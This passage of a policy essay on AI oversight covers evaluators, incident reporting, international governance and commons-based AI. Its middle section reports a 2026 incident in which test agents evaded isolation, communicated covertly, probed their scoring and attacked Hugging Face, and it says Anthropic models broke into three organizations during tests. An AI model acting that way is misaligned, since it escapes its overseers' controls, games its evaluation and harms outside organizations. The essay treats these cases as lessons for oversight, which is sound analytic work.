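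Embedded evaluators can learn more than an auditor who visits once a year because they see a model while the company is still building it. But the developers who invited them can limit what they see, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, a useful protection. But when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to publish can still improve that company's decisions, but cannot reliably warn anyone else.

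Government institutes have public money and security clearances, so they can examine dangerous capabilities that a company would not show to a private tester. The British and American institutes tested an upgraded Claude model in 2024, before its release, and published their findings. Anthropic, the model's developer, could have refused. The EU can demand access, so at least on paper developers can't refuse it. But the AI Office will need enough skilled staff to use this power, and AI developers are trying to hire the same people.

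Incident reports depend even more on the developer. California's law, as passed in 2025, counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. It separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether many serious near misses fit either description. Yet other developers most need to hear about near misses, because they still have time to prevent a similar accident.

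American aviation has a good model for reporting near misses. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report them to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons, and the aviation regulator usually gives people who report honest mistakes some protection from penalties. An equivalent for AI would need to hide the identities of companies as well as people. This is harder with five frontier developers than with thousands of pilots, so the system may also need to protect companies from punishment for what they report.

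### What outsiders learned from the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of these arrangements because the victim made it public before the developer responsible knew about it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. A rule requiring OpenAI to report incidents would not have helped before then, because the company did not know it had anything to report.

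METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. Other developers now know to check whether agents can communicate during a test and whether they have a reason to investigate the scoring system.

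Two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests, in incidents going back to April. The timing suggests that one company's failure may have led another to examine its own tests more closely, though it does not prove this. Such a response would be the kind of mutual adjustment Polanyi described.

Regulators learned more slowly. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, said the companies had filed incident reports but that these did not give her an overall picture. She had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

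Outsiders learned from this failure, but they were lucky. The agents attacked a company with enough expertise to notice and a reason to speak up, and OpenAI had kept records that investigators could examine. A smaller victim might not have noticed, and a less cooperative developer might have kept its records private. A good law would let victims report directly to regulators and require developers to preserve records of what their agents did. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models, which may reveal some problems that developers miss.

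### One international authority or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared a single international body with the existing mixture of forums. A central body may have more political power, and poor countries can more easily attend one set of meetings than many. Centralization also leaves less room for *forum shopping*, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is likely to favor it. In the 1980s, for instance, rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property into trade talks, where they had more leverage.

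But a central body can be slow to set up and hard to change. It also has to choose between strict rules that few countries will accept and weak rules that many will. Cihon and colleagues concluded that the details of its design matter most, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. For now, they thought researchers should monitor whether the scattered institutions were organizing themselves or failing.

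In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution paper, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) favor governing AI through many institutions. They oppose an international AI agency modeled on the one for atomic energy, an idea that OpenAI's Sam Altman and the UN secretary-general had supported. They compare good AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. They also expect overlapping efforts to provide natural experiments, some of which will fail.

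Kerry and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with the internet. The internet still works when one route closes because other routes can carry the same data, but if the United States refuses to limit a dangerous kind of AI, an agreement among thirty other countries cannot replace American participation. They cite an estimate that total American investment in AI was $763 billion, compared with $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. They also say that limits on military AI depend on the United States and China agreeing first, so for the most dangerous systems, only two members of a large network may matter.

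Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, is more hopeful about the other countries. He analyzed 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies, including the African Union and the G20, and found that these bodies had arrived at similar priorities by different means. Members of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, rely on officials to approve AI decisions, while ASEAN, a group of Southeast Asian countries, wants people to be told when AI has affected them. Turbov calls this "functional equivalence" and argues that governments can cooperate without adopting the same rules.

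It would be a valuable basis for cooperation, but policy documents only record what organizations intend. To show that two approaches are equivalent, someone would have to check whether people under each can get a wrong decision corrected. Turbov also argues that the bodies converged because they faced the same problems, not because they negotiated. Yet he notes that the G20 endorsed principles written by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, so at least some of the agreement came from copying.

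At the forum Tanner and colleagues describe, some participants said that reconciling overlapping rules takes effort that could go into improving safety, and that this burdens small organizations most. But participants also warned that harmonizing rules can lower everyone to the weakest standard. Their suggestions included shared definitions and mutual recognition of tests, which would save companies duplicated work while still letting a country set stricter requirements.

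A central authority would also need the consent of the countries it oversees. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a country's nuclear sites because that country has agreed to inspections. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year. An AI agency would likewise depend on the consent of the United States and China.

The best arrangement probably differs by task. Many bodies can study AI, test models and try out rules for ordinary uses, and they will learn more if their approaches differ. To prevent errors that could do irreversible harm across borders, the countries able to make them need common limits and a way to check each other's compliance. A treaty between two or three governments could provide both without creating a world authority over everything else.

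### Treating AI as a commons

Some scholars apply the Ostroms' ideas directly to AI. In *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union*, Decker describes the European AI Board, which represents EU member states, as a polycentric system within the EU's larger structure. He argues that such bodies can make regulation more responsive by involving more participants. For frontier models, though, the Board can only advise, and the Commission alone enforces the rules. If the Commission decides not to act against a developer, a member state that disagrees cannot enforce those rules itself. The EU is therefore another center of decision globally, but its own enforcement has little redundancy.

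In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) proposes that communities govern some of the resources AI depends on, which he sorts into data, computing power, models, shared knowledge and energy. He uses Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles to compare ten kinds of institution. In a data cooperative, for example, members jointly decide who may use their information. Hospitals can also train a model together without exchanging patients' records.

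The comparison shows what is missing. Garrido-Merchán judges that institutions for governing data are the best developed, but that almost none have penalties that start small. For example, if a member of a group of hospitals contributes corrupted data, the group can usually only expel it. Users of publicly funded computers also have little say in how those computers are run.

A commons is weakest where it relies on something it does not control. Garrido-Merchán calls this the compute bottleneck, since a cooperative that manages its data well may still need chips that only a few companies can afford. He also warns of "openwashing", in which a developer releases a model's weights but keeps the data behind it secret, gaining a reputation for openness while others still cannot reproduce its work. His conclusion that durable commons must combine several of these resources is plausible, but he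 bases it on a reading of published cases and has not tested whether combined institutions last longer.

BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, is an example of what such a commons can achieve. More than a thousand researchers built it together, trained it on a French public supercomputer, and published its weights and an account of its carbon emissions. It did not stay close to the best commercial models for long, and a similar project today would need far more computing power. But a commons could be useful without building the most powerful model. For example, it could maintain tests that no developer controls, or give university researchers enough computing power to check developers' claims.

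An AI cooperative could follow Ostrom's principles for running itself and still release a model that harms outsiders, just as a well-run village can drain its neighbors' river. Someone independent of the cooperative has to be able to hear the outsiders' complaints.
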